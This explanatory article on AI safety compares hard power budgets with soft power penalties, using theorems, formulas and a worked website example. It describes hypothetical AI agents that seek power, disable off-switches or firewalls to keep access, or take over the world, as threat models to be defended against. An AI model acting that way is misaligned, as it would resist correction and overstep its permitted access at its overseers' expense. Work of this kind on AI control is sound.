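# Hard resource budgets and soft power penalties for AI systems

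## Budgets, penalties and measured power: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a program that plays a game, a robot in a factory, or a language model that can run commands and call other software. AI safety researchers use "power" to mean how much an agent could achieve from its present position across many possible goals. An agent with money, computing time, passwords and freedom from interruption has more power than one without them. Designers who want to keep that power small have two basic options, a budget or a penalty. A budget is a fixed upper limit that applies however much the agent could improve its task score by exceeding it. A penalty subtracts from the task score for each unit of power, so the agent can still take more power when that raises its score by more than the penalty.

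### Why power helps with almost any goal

The worry behind both options is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might turn the whole planet into computing hardware. The agent would do this without malice, because more hardware makes a proof more likely and its goal includes no reason to leave the planet alone.

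Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are model worlds with a finite set of states, where each action leads to a next state with a known probability. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. Suppose that an agent can go left or right, and that the region on the right contains a copy of everything on the left plus some further states. If a reward function makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the left region with those of its copy gives a reward function that makes right the best choice. The reverse does not always work, because the best states on the right may be ones that the left lacks, so more reward functions favour right than left. Shutdown often resembles the left region, because an agent that is switched off stays in one state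 permanently, while an active agent can still reach many.

The theorem concerns agents that optimize perfectly, and it counts reward functions without predicting which of them a real training process would produce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges arguments that move from the claim that power would help an agent achieve many goals to the claim that agents with many goals will pursue power. Tests of trained models do not settle whether they will, either. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) scored a language model's answers for reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour, and cautioned that a high score would not show that the model has an internal goal or that the behaviour persists in other contexts.

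Budgets and penalties are useful even if the stronger claim is false. They are useful whenever some plan that gains power scores better on the task than the plans that do not, because an agent that searches for high scores may find it.

### Putting a number on power

A limit on power needs a measure of power. The usual approach starts from a list of auxiliary goals, which the agent is not pursuing and which serve only as test cases. For each goal, the designer asks how well the agent could do from its current state if it turned to that goal entirely. This is the goal's attainable value, V. Measured power is the average:

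P(s) = [V₁(s) + V₂(s) + … + Vₙ(s)] / n

Here s is the agent's current state and n is the number of auxiliary goals. The formula fits everyday judgements about power, since money raises attainable value for many goals and physical restraint lowers it for most of them.

Turner, Smith and their co-authors made two corrections to the plain average. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it grows without limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Their measure therefore subtracts the current reward and rescales the rest:

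POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle permanently in the better of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine such states to choose from, it would be 9/10. Each new option adds less than the one before, so a designer who sets a limit on POWER cannot assume that doubling the options doubles the measured power.

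The result also depends on the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal on the list is to be in the shutdown state, that state is measured as the most powerful. They avoid this problem by proving a theorem that holds for most ways of weighting the goals, but someone who builds a budget or penalty has to choose a particular list.

Empowerment is an older alternative that needs no list of goals. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state, which is roughly how much the agent's choices can determine what happens next.

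Both measures quantify the agent's own power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures what humans can attain, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the best-known penalties are computed from the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. The objection has merit, because an agent that deletes a company's only backups may gain nothing for itself and stay well inside a budget on its own power, yet leave the company far less able to act.

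### Two rules and one example

Let u be the utility of a plan, meaning its score on the task, and let P be the measured power that the plan involves. The penalty rule is

maximize u − λP

where the penalty weight λ (lambda) is the amount of task score that one unit of power costs. The budget rule is

maximize u, subject to P ≤ B

where B is the largest amount of power that a plan may involve.

To see the difference, suppose a firm asks an agent to speed up its website. The agent can do nothing, make a modest repair with the login it already has, make a larger change that requires control of several servers, or carry out a sweeping rebuild that requires administrator rights over the whole network. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

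| Plan | Utility u | Power P | Within a budget of 4? | Score with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Modest | 0.5 | 1 | yes | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 4 | yes | 0.2 |
| Sweeping | 1.0 | 10 | no | 0 |

With a budget of 4, the agent cannot choose the sweeping plan, so it picks the middle plan, which has the highest utility of the remaining three. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it picks the modest plan, because switching to the middle plan would add 0.1 to the utility but 0.3 to the penalty.

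Each rule has a weakness. Under a budget, the agent has no reason to save power below the limit, so it will use three more units for a utility gain of 0.1, or even 0.001. A penalty discourages the use of every unit, but the agent will still use any amount of power if the gain is large enough. If sweeping had a utility of 5 instead of 1, its score with λ = 0.1 would be 4 and the agent would choose it, while the budget of 4 units would still exclude it. Theorems are needed to establish which plans each rule can select as B and λ vary.

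### Where a limit can sit

The inequality P ≤ B doesn't specify how the limit is enforced. A limit can be enforced from outside the agent, within its optimization, or through its score, and each method depends on different conditions to work.

A system outside the agent can enforce a cap, as with a disk quota, a spending limit on a payment card or a permission that an administrator has withheld. In the example, the network would deny administrator rights regardless of what the agent wanted. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who also propose power penalties, include a general rule of this type, the principle of least privilege, among their principles of safe design. Under this rule, an agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires.

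*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of an enforced cap on the power of language-model agents. Many such agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside software. The paper defines an agent's power as the set of tools available to it at a given moment. A plugin on the server that supplies the tools predicts which of them could lead to an unsafe state and removes those before the agent chooses its next action. A second layer blocks a tool call if the plugin predicts that its result would be unsafe. In the paper's example, an agent with access to an administrator account disables a firewall to keep that access; without the tool for doing so, it opens specific ports instead. The limit works without the agent's cooperation, but it relies on a trained model's predictions, so a dangerous tool that the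 model fails to recognize stays available. Enforced caps have also failed in deployed systems for more ordinary reasons, such as permissions that were too broad.

When the limit is a constraint in the objective, the agent's own planning or training procedure has to discard plans that exceed it, because no outside mechanism blocks them. The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes one total, such as reward, while keeping other expected totals within set bounds. In the website example, the agent could take the administrator rights but doesn't, because its procedure admits only plans with P of at most 4. This works as long as the agent estimates P correctly and the procedure enforces the bound. If the agent mistakenly estimates the sweeping plan's P at 3, nothing else prevents it from carrying out the plan.

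A penalty lowers the sweeping plan's score but leaves the plan both available and admissible. As with a constraint, the designer has to trust the estimate of P, but must also have chosen λ well relative to the largest possible task gain. A designer can combine several of these methods, for instance by enforcing a cap on permissions and adding a penalty that discourages needless use of whatever the cap allows.

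### Where the proposals came from

Penalties entered the AI safety literature as a way to limit an agent's impact on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the difficulty of writing down everything that a powerful system must not do. They proposed to give it a simple goal and to penalize it for changing the world, with the combined utility

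U = u − μR

where u is the ordinary goal, R measures impact, and μ plays the part of λ. One of their ways to define R compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody ever switched it on, across millions or billions of unrelated variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that gained great power, they reasoned, could hardly avoid disturbing some of them.

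They also saw that an AI might accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain. To prevent this, they required u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, and left R without one. If u lies between 0 and 1 and an idle agent scores 0, no plan with λP above 1 can score higher than doing nothing. With λ = 0.1, this excludes every plan that involves more than 10 units of power. A bounded task score therefore makes the penalty act as a loose cap on power, provided that the bound is real and the estimate of P is right.

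Proposals to penalize power soon followed those to penalize impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing an agent's empowerment to keep the agent out of positions from which it could easily do damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gave a reason to prefer penalties to explicit constraints, which tend to be task-specific and require a lot of human input. It proposed penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

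Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses the attainable values described above. Before each action the agent works out, for every auxiliary goal, how much the action would change its attainable value compared with doing nothing. It adds up the absolute changes, divides by a scaling term, multiplies by λ and subtracts the result from its reward:

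adjusted reward = R(s,a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|] / scale(s)

Here a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the attainable value of auxiliary goal i after the step in question. The formula penalizes changes in power, both gains and losses, whereas P in the four-plan example is a level of power. The penalty covers gains to deter the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, avoiding shutdown raises its attainable values, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

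The method's penalty can also stop an agent from doing useful work. In the original paper's small grid worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which no auxiliary goal is attainable. The scaled penalty for finishing is then exactly 1, so the net reward is 1 − λ and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety and no formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

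Turner has described the method's limit on power as a tradeoff, not a hard cap. It steers an agent away from power that its task does not need, but the agent may still take more power if that would really help with its task. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed "power aversion" as a research problem. They suggested that AI models could estimate other agents' power and that developers could use those estimates to penalize models directly for seeking power. They also suggested predicting what types of power a task requires, and how much, before an agent starts on it. A designer could use such a prediction equally well to set a budget or a penalty.

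### What separates a budget from a penalty

The comparison between hard budgets and soft penalties depends on three questions. The first is what a designer can guarantee about an agent's power under each rule, whether the guarantee covers every run or only the average, and what assumptions it requires. The second is how much useful work the agent still does, since a tight budget can exclude a good plan and a large penalty can make doing nothing the best choice. The third is how an optimizer behaves under a power budget. It may use the whole budget for small gains, as the choice of middle over modest suggests, and it may find ways to gain power that the measure does not count.

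## Choosing one plan: a cap and a price compared by theorem

Suppose an agent has to pick one plan from a finite list, knows exactly how much utility and power each plan involves, and follows its rule perfectly. One can then prove which plans it will choose under a budget, which acts as a cap on power, and under a penalty, which acts as a price. Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, proved the central results in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, writing as TurnTrout (2020). He uses I for a plan's impact. His constrained rule maximizes u subject to I ≤ R, so R corresponds to B. His scaled rule maximizes u − I/R, so R = 1/λ, the amount of impact the agent will accept for one unit of utility. Raising R makes the agent bolder under either rule. The post is about impact, but its proofs rely only on I being a non-negative number attached to each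 plan, so measured power P can replace it.

The rules lead to the same choice at the extremes. When R is close to zero, the agent picks the best of the plans that involve the least power. When R is large enough, it picks the plan with the highest utility, as if there were no limit. In between, the rules can lead to quite different choices.

### Which plans each rule can select

In the website example, idle has utility 0 and power 0, modest has 0.5 and 1, middle has 0.6 and 4, and sweeping has 1 and 10. The agent chooses each plan under the following limits:

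| Plan | Cap B | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | below 1 | above 0.5 |
| Modest | from 1 to just under 4 | between 1/18 and 0.5 |
| Middle | from 4 to just under 10 | never |
| Sweeping | 10 or more | below 1/18 |

A designer can get the middle plan with a cap of 4 but not with any price. As the price λ falls past 1/18 (about 0.056), the agent switches directly from using 1 unit of power to using 10.

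TurnTrout's Lemma 3 shows that this asymmetry runs in only one direction, because if some price selects a plan, some cap selects it too. Suppose the agent chooses plan a at a certain price, and we replace the price with a cap equal to a's power. Any other plan within the cap uses no more power than a, so if it had higher utility, it would also have scored higher under the price, and the agent would have chosen it instead. Plan a therefore has the highest utility within the cap.

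The converse fails because a plan can be the best one within a cap and still offer too little utility for its power. On a graph of utility against power, the straight line from modest to sweeping has a height of about 0.67 at 4 units of power. Middle uses 4 units but has a utility of only 0.6, so it lies below the line, and at every price either modest or sweeping scores higher. Middle would need a utility above 2/3 to score highest at some price. An agent that can choose at random between modest and sweeping can reach the points between them on the line, but an agent that has to commit to one plan cannot.

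Lemma 3 also shows that as the designer gradually loosens the limit, a price leads the agent through some of the plans that a cap would, in the same order, and through no others. So if no catastrophic plan comes before a certain useful plan under the cap, none comes before it under the price. This favours prices, but the plans that a price skips may include the one the designer wanted.

### When a costlier plan wins

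Theorem 4 gives the price at which the agent switches to a costlier plan. Let plan b have more utility and more power than plan a. Under a price, b has the higher score when

u(b) − λP(b) > u(a) − λP(a)

which rearranges to

λ < [u(b) − u(a)] / [P(b) − P(a)]

The right-hand side is the extra utility that b provides per extra unit of power. Compared with idle, modest provides 0.5 per unit, middle 0.15 and sweeping 0.1. So as the price falls, modest is the first plan to become worth choosing, when λ reaches 0.5.

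From then on, the agent compares the other plans with modest instead of idle. Middle adds 0.1 utility to modest for 3 more units of power, or about 0.033 per unit. Sweeping adds 0.5 for 9 more units, or about 0.056 per unit, so the agent switches to sweeping first. Middle ties with modest only when λ falls to 1/30, where both score about 0.47 and sweeping scores 0.67.

Sweeping provided 0.1 utility per unit of power compared with idle, but only 0.056 compared with modest. Theorem 8, which TurnTrout calls "Deals get worse over time", shows that such a drop always happens. Suppose b overtakes a at a higher price than c does, and c has more utility than b. The rate for moving from a to c is the average of the rates from a to b and from b to c, weighted by the power each step adds. The rate from a to b is above that average, so the rate from b to c must be below it. In the example, the first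 unit of power provides 0.5 and the next nine provide 0.056 each, which averages 0.1.

The post illustrates the theorem with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone choosing between them should take the route only if an hour of their time is worth less than about $8.33, because the three extra hours add only $25. The route's average pay of $11.25 an hour would be the right threshold only if they couldn't mow the lawn instead.

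Under a price, then, a good low-power plan gives some protection against a high-power one, but only while the good plan is available. At λ = 0.06, modest scores 0.44, sweeping 0.40 and middle 0.36, so the agent picks modest. If the login that modest relies on stops working, the agent switches to sweeping and uses ten times as much power, even though the price is the same. Under a cap of 4, losing modest makes no difference, because the agent would choose middle anyway. Under a cap of 1, an agent that lost modest would do nothing. A designer who sets a price for one list of plans therefore cannot assume that it is safe for another.

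### Changing the units of utility

The scale of a utility function is often arbitrary. A programmer might give the agent 1 point for a finished task or 100, and the choice wouldn't change the behavior of an agent with no power limit or of one under a cap. Multiplying every utility by 100 doesn't change the order of the plans or which ones fit within the cap, so with B = 4 the agent still picks middle.

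Under a price of 0.1, the same change moves the agent from modest to sweeping. Modest now scores 50 − 0.1 = 49.9, middle scores 59.6 and sweeping scores 99. To restore the original choice, the designer would have to multiply λ by 100 as well. Proposition 12 in TurnTrout's post covers both cases. Multiplying utility by a positive number doesn't change the choices under a cap, but the choices under a price stay the same only if impact is multiplied by the same number. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the choices under either rule.

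A cap requires even less information than the proposition suggests. It depends on how the plans rank, not on whether sweeping is slightly better than middle or a thousand times better. A price depends on the size of that difference, and an error in estimating it can change the agent's choice. Both rules depend on the units of power. If a new version of the power measure doubles every reading, the designer has to double the cap B or halve the price λ.

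### Small gains below a cap

A cap does worse when extra power brings almost no benefit, because it gives the agent no reason to save power below the limit. If a single plan called tuning, with a utility of 0.501 and a power of 4, replaces middle and sweeping, an agent with a cap of 4 picks tuning over modest. TurnTrout's version of the constrained rule would also pick tuning, because it favours the plan with less impact only when there is a tie.

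With a price of λ = 0.1, the agent chooses modest, which scores 0.4, over tuning, which scores 0.101. By Theorem 4, it would choose tuning only if λ were below 0.001/3, or about 0.0003.

Neither rule alone, with the same setting in both examples, selects the middle plan in the original example and the modest plan here. A cap of 4 selects tuning here, and no price selects middle in the original. A combined rule that allows only plans with P ≤ 4 and maximizes u − 0.01P among them gives both results. In the original example, the cap excludes sweeping, and middle beats modest by 0.56 to 0.49. In the new one, modest beats tuning by 0.49 to 0.461. Any λ between about 0.0003 and 0.033 gives the same result. The designer still has to choose a price, but if it is too low, the agent can take unnecessary power only up to the cap and cannot choose the sweeping plan.

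### The ceiling that a price implies

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal relied on the fact that a price acts as a loose cap when utility has an upper bound. The general formula also shows how to tighten that cap. Let u_max be the bound, and let u_idle be the utility of doing nothing, which uses no power. A plan with power P scores at most u_max − λP, so it can beat idling only if

P < (u_max − u_idle) / λ

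In the website example with λ = 0.1, this is the familiar ceiling of 10 units. It gets lower if the agent has something better to do than nothing. For any available plan a, the same argument shows that a competing plan must have

P < P(a) + [u_max − u(a)] / λ

When the modest plan is available, the ceiling is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6 units. Without that plan, the ceiling is 10 units, as long as the agent can always do nothing.

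A designer could choose λ so that the ceiling matches a desired cap, but this makes the agent more cautious than the cap would. To rule out every plan above 4 units, regardless of the other plans available, λ must be at least 0.25. At λ = 0.25, a plan that uses 2 units must achieve more than half of the maximum utility to beat idling, and a plan that uses all 4 can at best tie with it. Middle scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent chooses modest. In this example, the agent achieves 0.1 less utility when the guarantee comes from a price than when it comes from a cap.

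TurnTrout had already used a ceiling of this kind in 2018, when he proposed attainable utility preservation, to give an agent an "impact budget". His unit was the penalty for a small reference action, such as running a device that makes one paperclip. The designer picks a number N, and the agent maximizes

u − penalty / (N × impact unit)

Utility lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing carries no penalty. An action with an expected penalty of more than N units would therefore score below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. In one of his worked examples, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. The scaled penalty for that is 1.9, more than the goal can be worth, so the agent lets itself be switched off.

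This ceiling applies to each plan when the agent evaluates it, so an agent that keeps making new plans can exceed it in total. In the same post, TurnTrout considers a button that carries a penalty of 0.1 per press and offers 0.5 in expected utility. No single plan would include more than five presses. But if the agent presses the button, has bad luck and then plans again from scratch, the earlier penalty no longer counts and pressing looks worthwhile again, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. His solution was to count past penalties when evaluating new plans, and to reset the total only at the end of a long period.

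### How large a gap the designer needs

A designer who does not know the right price can start with a high one and lower it until the agent does something useful. The danger is that a catastrophic plan becomes the agent's best option before the designer expects it. TurnTrout therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a gap between useful plans and catastrophic ones. Let R_sat be a value of R by which the agent has certainly moved on from plans that are too weak to be useful, and let R_cat be a value below which it cannot choose a catastrophe. The gap is an α-buffer if

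R_cat / R_sat ≥ 1 + α

With α = 1, for example, R_cat is at least twice R_sat.

Theorem 11 calculates the gap from four numbers: the least power any catastrophic plan involves (P_cat), the most power any reasonable plan involves (P_sat), the lowest utility that counts as reasonable (u_low), and the utility of the best reasonable plan (u_high). It leaves out any plan for which another plan offers more utility with no more power, since the agent would never choose the worse one. Utility again lies between 0 and 1.

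Compare the best reasonable plan with any plan whose utility is below u_low. Switching to the reasonable plan gains more than u_high − u_low and costs at most P_sat in extra power. By Theorem 4, the agent prefers the reasonable plan once R reaches

R_sat = P_sat / (u_high − u_low)

Now compare a catastrophic plan with a reasonable one. Switching to the catastrophe costs at least P_cat − P_sat in extra power and gains at most 1 − u_low, so the agent will not do it while R is below

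R_cat = (P_cat − P_sat) / (1 − u_low)

Dividing one by the other gives the condition for an α-buffer:

(P_cat/P_sat − 1) × (u_high − u_low) / (1 − u_low) ≥ 1 + α

A simpler condition compares the catastrophe with doing nothing and requires (P_cat/P_sat) × (u_high − u_low) ≥ 1 + α. The longer condition is easier to satisfy only if P_cat/P_sat is greater than 1/u_low, although TurnTrout describes it as always easier. Both conditions are valid, so a designer can use whichever gives the larger buffer.

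The post applies these formulas to a case where every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7. The simpler condition gives 1 + α = 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2. The longer one gives 1 + α = 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α = 3.5. The post mistakenly calls this "4.5-buffering", though an exercise in its appendix applies the formula correctly. A designer who used α = 4.5 would conclude that R can be raised to 5.5 times R_sat, but the theorem covers only values up to 4.5 times R_sat.

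The theorem uses a range of reasonable plans instead of the one plan that the designer has in mind, because another plan with almost the same utility and slightly less power can keep the agent from choosing that one until R is very large. TurnTrout notes that when a computer stores utilities as 32-bit numbers, two of them may differ by only 10⁻⁷, and the best general bound on the R at which a given plan appears is then ten million times the plan's impact. With a range, it doesn't matter which of the reasonable plans the agent chooses.

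In the website example, suppose sweeping is the catastrophe and any plan with a utility from 0.3 to 0.5 counts as reasonable. The longer condition gives 9 × 0.2/0.7, or about 2.6. The actual gap is much wider, since the agent switches to modest at R = 2 and to sweeping at R = 18, a ratio of 9. If the designer extends the range to 0.6 so that middle also counts as reasonable, P_sat rises from 1 to 4 and both conditions give less than 1, so the guarantee is lost even though the agent would make the same choices as before. The theorem's guarantee is therefore stronger when the designer leaves high-power plans out of the reasonable range.

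A buffer is a ratio, so it does not determine the starting value of R. R = 1 may already be above R_cat if the units of impact are large. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. He also acknowledges that the designer will estimate the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts informally. If the measure assigns a low number to some catastrophic plan, the true P_cat is lower than the designer thinks and the calculated buffer is wrong. A cap has the same problem, because it could allow such a plan.

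### The objection from enormous utilities

Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, asked what would happen if the AI found a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He wrote that such a plan would probably involve taking over the universe and that he would not want the AI to carry it out. He preferred a cap because any ordinary cap would exclude the plan, whereas a price would have to be around 10⁹⁵⁰ per unit of impact to prevent it. TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, and that there is no problem as long as the condition in Theorem 11 holds.

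Whether this answers Hobson depends on where the bound comes from. If the designer cuts utility off at the value of a finished task, taking over the universe is worth no more than doing the job well, and the price easily rules it out. If the designer instead divides every utility by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to fit them all between 0 and 1, a plan that was worth 10 becomes worth 10⁻⁹⁹⁹. The differences between ordinary plans are then so small that the condition in Theorem 11 fails, and any price low enough to make ordinary work worthwhile also makes the takeover worthwhile. So the reply succeeds if the task really has a maximum value that an ordinary plan can come close to, an assumption that a cap does not need.

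TurnTrout added that there are "good theoretical reasons not to use constraints", apart from computational ones, but he did not name them in the exchange. The post gives two reasons for his focus on the scaled rule. It captures diminishing returns, which is a real advantage, as the tuning plan shows, and it tends to place catastrophes further along as R increases. In the website example, sweeping appears at R = 18 under the scaled rule and at R = 10 under the constrained rule. But modest also appears later, at 2 instead of 1, so the ratio between the two values of R is 9 with the price and 10 with the cap. That ratio is what protects a designer who loosens the limit step by step.

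In the same reply he granted that the buffer is simpler to calculate for a cap, where it is the power of the first catastrophic plan divided by that of the first reasonable one. For a price, the buffer also depends on utility. Suppose the agent can idle, carry out one reasonable plan with utility u, or cause a catastrophe with utility 1 and ten times the reasonable plan's power. The cap's buffer is 10 whatever u is. The price's buffer, from Theorem 4, is 9u/(1 − u), which is 81 if u is 0.9 but only 2.25 if u is 0.2. The price leaves more room for error than the cap only when the reasonable plan achieves more than 10/19, or slightly over half, of the catastrophe's utility.

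## Power budgets that hold on average

In the website example the agent makes one choice and knows what each plan will do. Most agents act over many steps with uncertain results, so a budget has to apply to a whole way of behaving. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With a power budget, the problem is

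maximize U(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to P(π) = E[Σ γᵗ p(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

Here r is the task reward at step t, p is the measured power at that step, and γ is the discount rate. E is the expected value, the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

This budget averages power over time. Apart from the discount, holding 10 units for one step adds as much to the total as holding 1 unit for ten steps. The discount gives later power less weight. With γ = 0.9, holding 10 units at step 20 adds only about 1.2 to the total. The budget also averages over runs, so an agent's total can go far above B in some runs if it stays below B in others.

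### The lottery

Suppose the agent in the website example has a budget of 4 on its expected power and may choose its plan at random. If it picks the sweeping plan with probability q and the modest plan otherwise, its expected power is 10q + (1 − q), which equals 4 when q = 1/3. Its expected utility is then 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.667. The middle plan uses the same expected power but gives a utility of only 0.6, so the best policy is to randomize between the sweeping and modest plans. This policy meets the budget exactly, but the agent takes administrator rights over the whole network in a third of its runs.

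For any average budget B between 1 and 10, the best policy picks sweeping with probability (B − 1)/9. A cap of 9.9 on every run would rule out sweeping, but an average budget of 9.9 allows it in almost 99 runs out of 100. To limit sweeping to one run in 100, the designer would have to set B to 1.09.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give the same argument for a driver who must keep the chance of failure at or below 1%. One path has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while the other has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. Only the first path meets the limit by itself, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 15 and a failure rate of exactly 1%. They prove that a problem with K constraints never requires randomizing over more than K + 1 plans, so a single power budget requires at most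 two. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for a class of long-running problems by counting only the constraints that restrict the best policy. One random draw at the start is also enough for those problems.

An average budget of B units limits how often an agent can use a dangerous plan. If power is never negative, a plan that uses P units can appear in at most a fraction B/P of runs, because otherwise those runs alone would push the average over B. With B = 4, a plan that uses 10 units can appear in at most 40% of runs, and one that uses 400 units in at most 1%. The same budget would limit Hobson's plan of taking over the universe, which has an impact of 10⁵⁰, to a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

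The protection depends on a measure that gives very dangerous plans very high readings, which Turner and colleagues' POWER measure does not do. When rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its readings range only from 1/2 to 1, so the share B/P can never fall below one half. A designer could get a useful bound by first subtracting the lowest possible reading from every reading.

Some designers will not want a lottery. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and why they got a particular result. Recording the random numbers makes the decision reproducible but does not answer those questions. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one. With a budget of 9.9, for example, the lottery gives 0.994 and the best single plan gives 0.6.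 The best deterministic policy can also be hard to find. The post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every large problem.

### Finding the price that matches a budget

The lottery has a close connection to the penalty rule. The Lagrangian turns the budget into a price:

L(π, λ) = U(π) − λ[P(π) − B]

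L subtracts λ for each unit of expected power above B and adds λ for each unit below B. For any fixed λ, the term λB is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes L also maximizes the penalized score U − λP.

The dual function d(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. It is never lower than the best return within the budget, because L subtracts nothing from the return of a policy that stays within the budget and may add to it. The lowest value of d(λ) is therefore the tightest upper bound that d(λ) gives on the best return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap.

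In the website example with B = 4, the sweeping plan is best when λ is below 1/18, and d(λ) = 1 − 6λ, which falls as λ rises. Between 1/18 and 1/2, the modest plan is best and d(λ) = 0.5 + 3λ, which rises. The two lines meet at λ = 1/18, where d is 0.667. The lottery also achieves 0.667, so it leaves no duality gap. An agent that must commit to one plan can get only 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.067. Ono and colleagues prove that the gain from randomizing always equals the duality gap of the problem without randomization.

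The multiplier also gives the value of a slightly larger budget. Raising B from 4 to 5 adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the best expected utility.

A designer rarely knows the right multiplier in advance, but can find it by trial and adjustment:

1. Fix λ and find the policy that maximizes the penalized score.
2. Run that policy and measure the power P that it uses.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(P − B), or with 0 if the result is negative.
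4. Repeat with the new λ.

The step size η sets how strongly the price reacts. If the agent uses more than its budget, power becomes more expensive, and if it uses less, power becomes cheaper. With η = 0.01 and a starting price of zero, the website agent behaves as follows:

| Run | λ before | Plan | Power | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Sweeping | 10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Modest | 1 | 0.03 |
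| 3 | 0.03 | Sweeping | 10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | Modest | 1 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | Modest | 1 | 0.03 |

Run 6 starts with the same penalty per unit of power as run 3, so the pattern of one sweeping run and two modest ones repeats forever. Over each cycle, power averages 4 units and utility averages 0.667, as in the lottery, although the agent never randomizes. The penalty rate never settles, because each run uses either 6 units too many or 3 too few.

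Starting with a high λ delays the dangerous plan, sweeping, but doesn't prevent it. The agent chooses sweeping in its first run if λ starts at 0, and in run 29 if λ starts at 1, after idling for 13 runs and choosing modest for 15.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for a very wide class of problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The theorem requires that rewards and power readings be bounded, that some policy use strictly less power than the budget, and that the agent be free to use any policy, including random ones. Under these conditions, the lowest value of d(λ) equals the best return within the budget.

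Expected return is a complicated function of the policy, so the proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected power are both weighted sums of these shares.

Averaging the shares of the best policies for budgets of 2 and 6 gives the shares of a third policy. In each state, this policy picks every action with a probability equal to that action's fraction of the time spent in the state under the averaged shares. Its expected power is at most 4, and its return is the average of the other two returns. The best return for a budget of 4 is therefore at least as high as that average. In the website example, the best returns for budgets of 2 and 6 are 0.556 and 0.778, and their average is the 0.667 that the lottery achieves.

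The same argument works for any two budgets, so a graph of the best return against the budget never bends upwards. At every budget, a straight line touches the graph without crossing it, and its slope is the matching penalty per unit of power. Choosing randomly between the modest and sweeping plans can achieve any point on the line between them. The middle plan lay below that line, so the best return for a budget of 4 is now on the line.

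When the transition probabilities are known, the occupation measure can also be used to write the problem as a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) describes this method, which computes the policy from the program's solution and doesn't require searching for a penalty weight.

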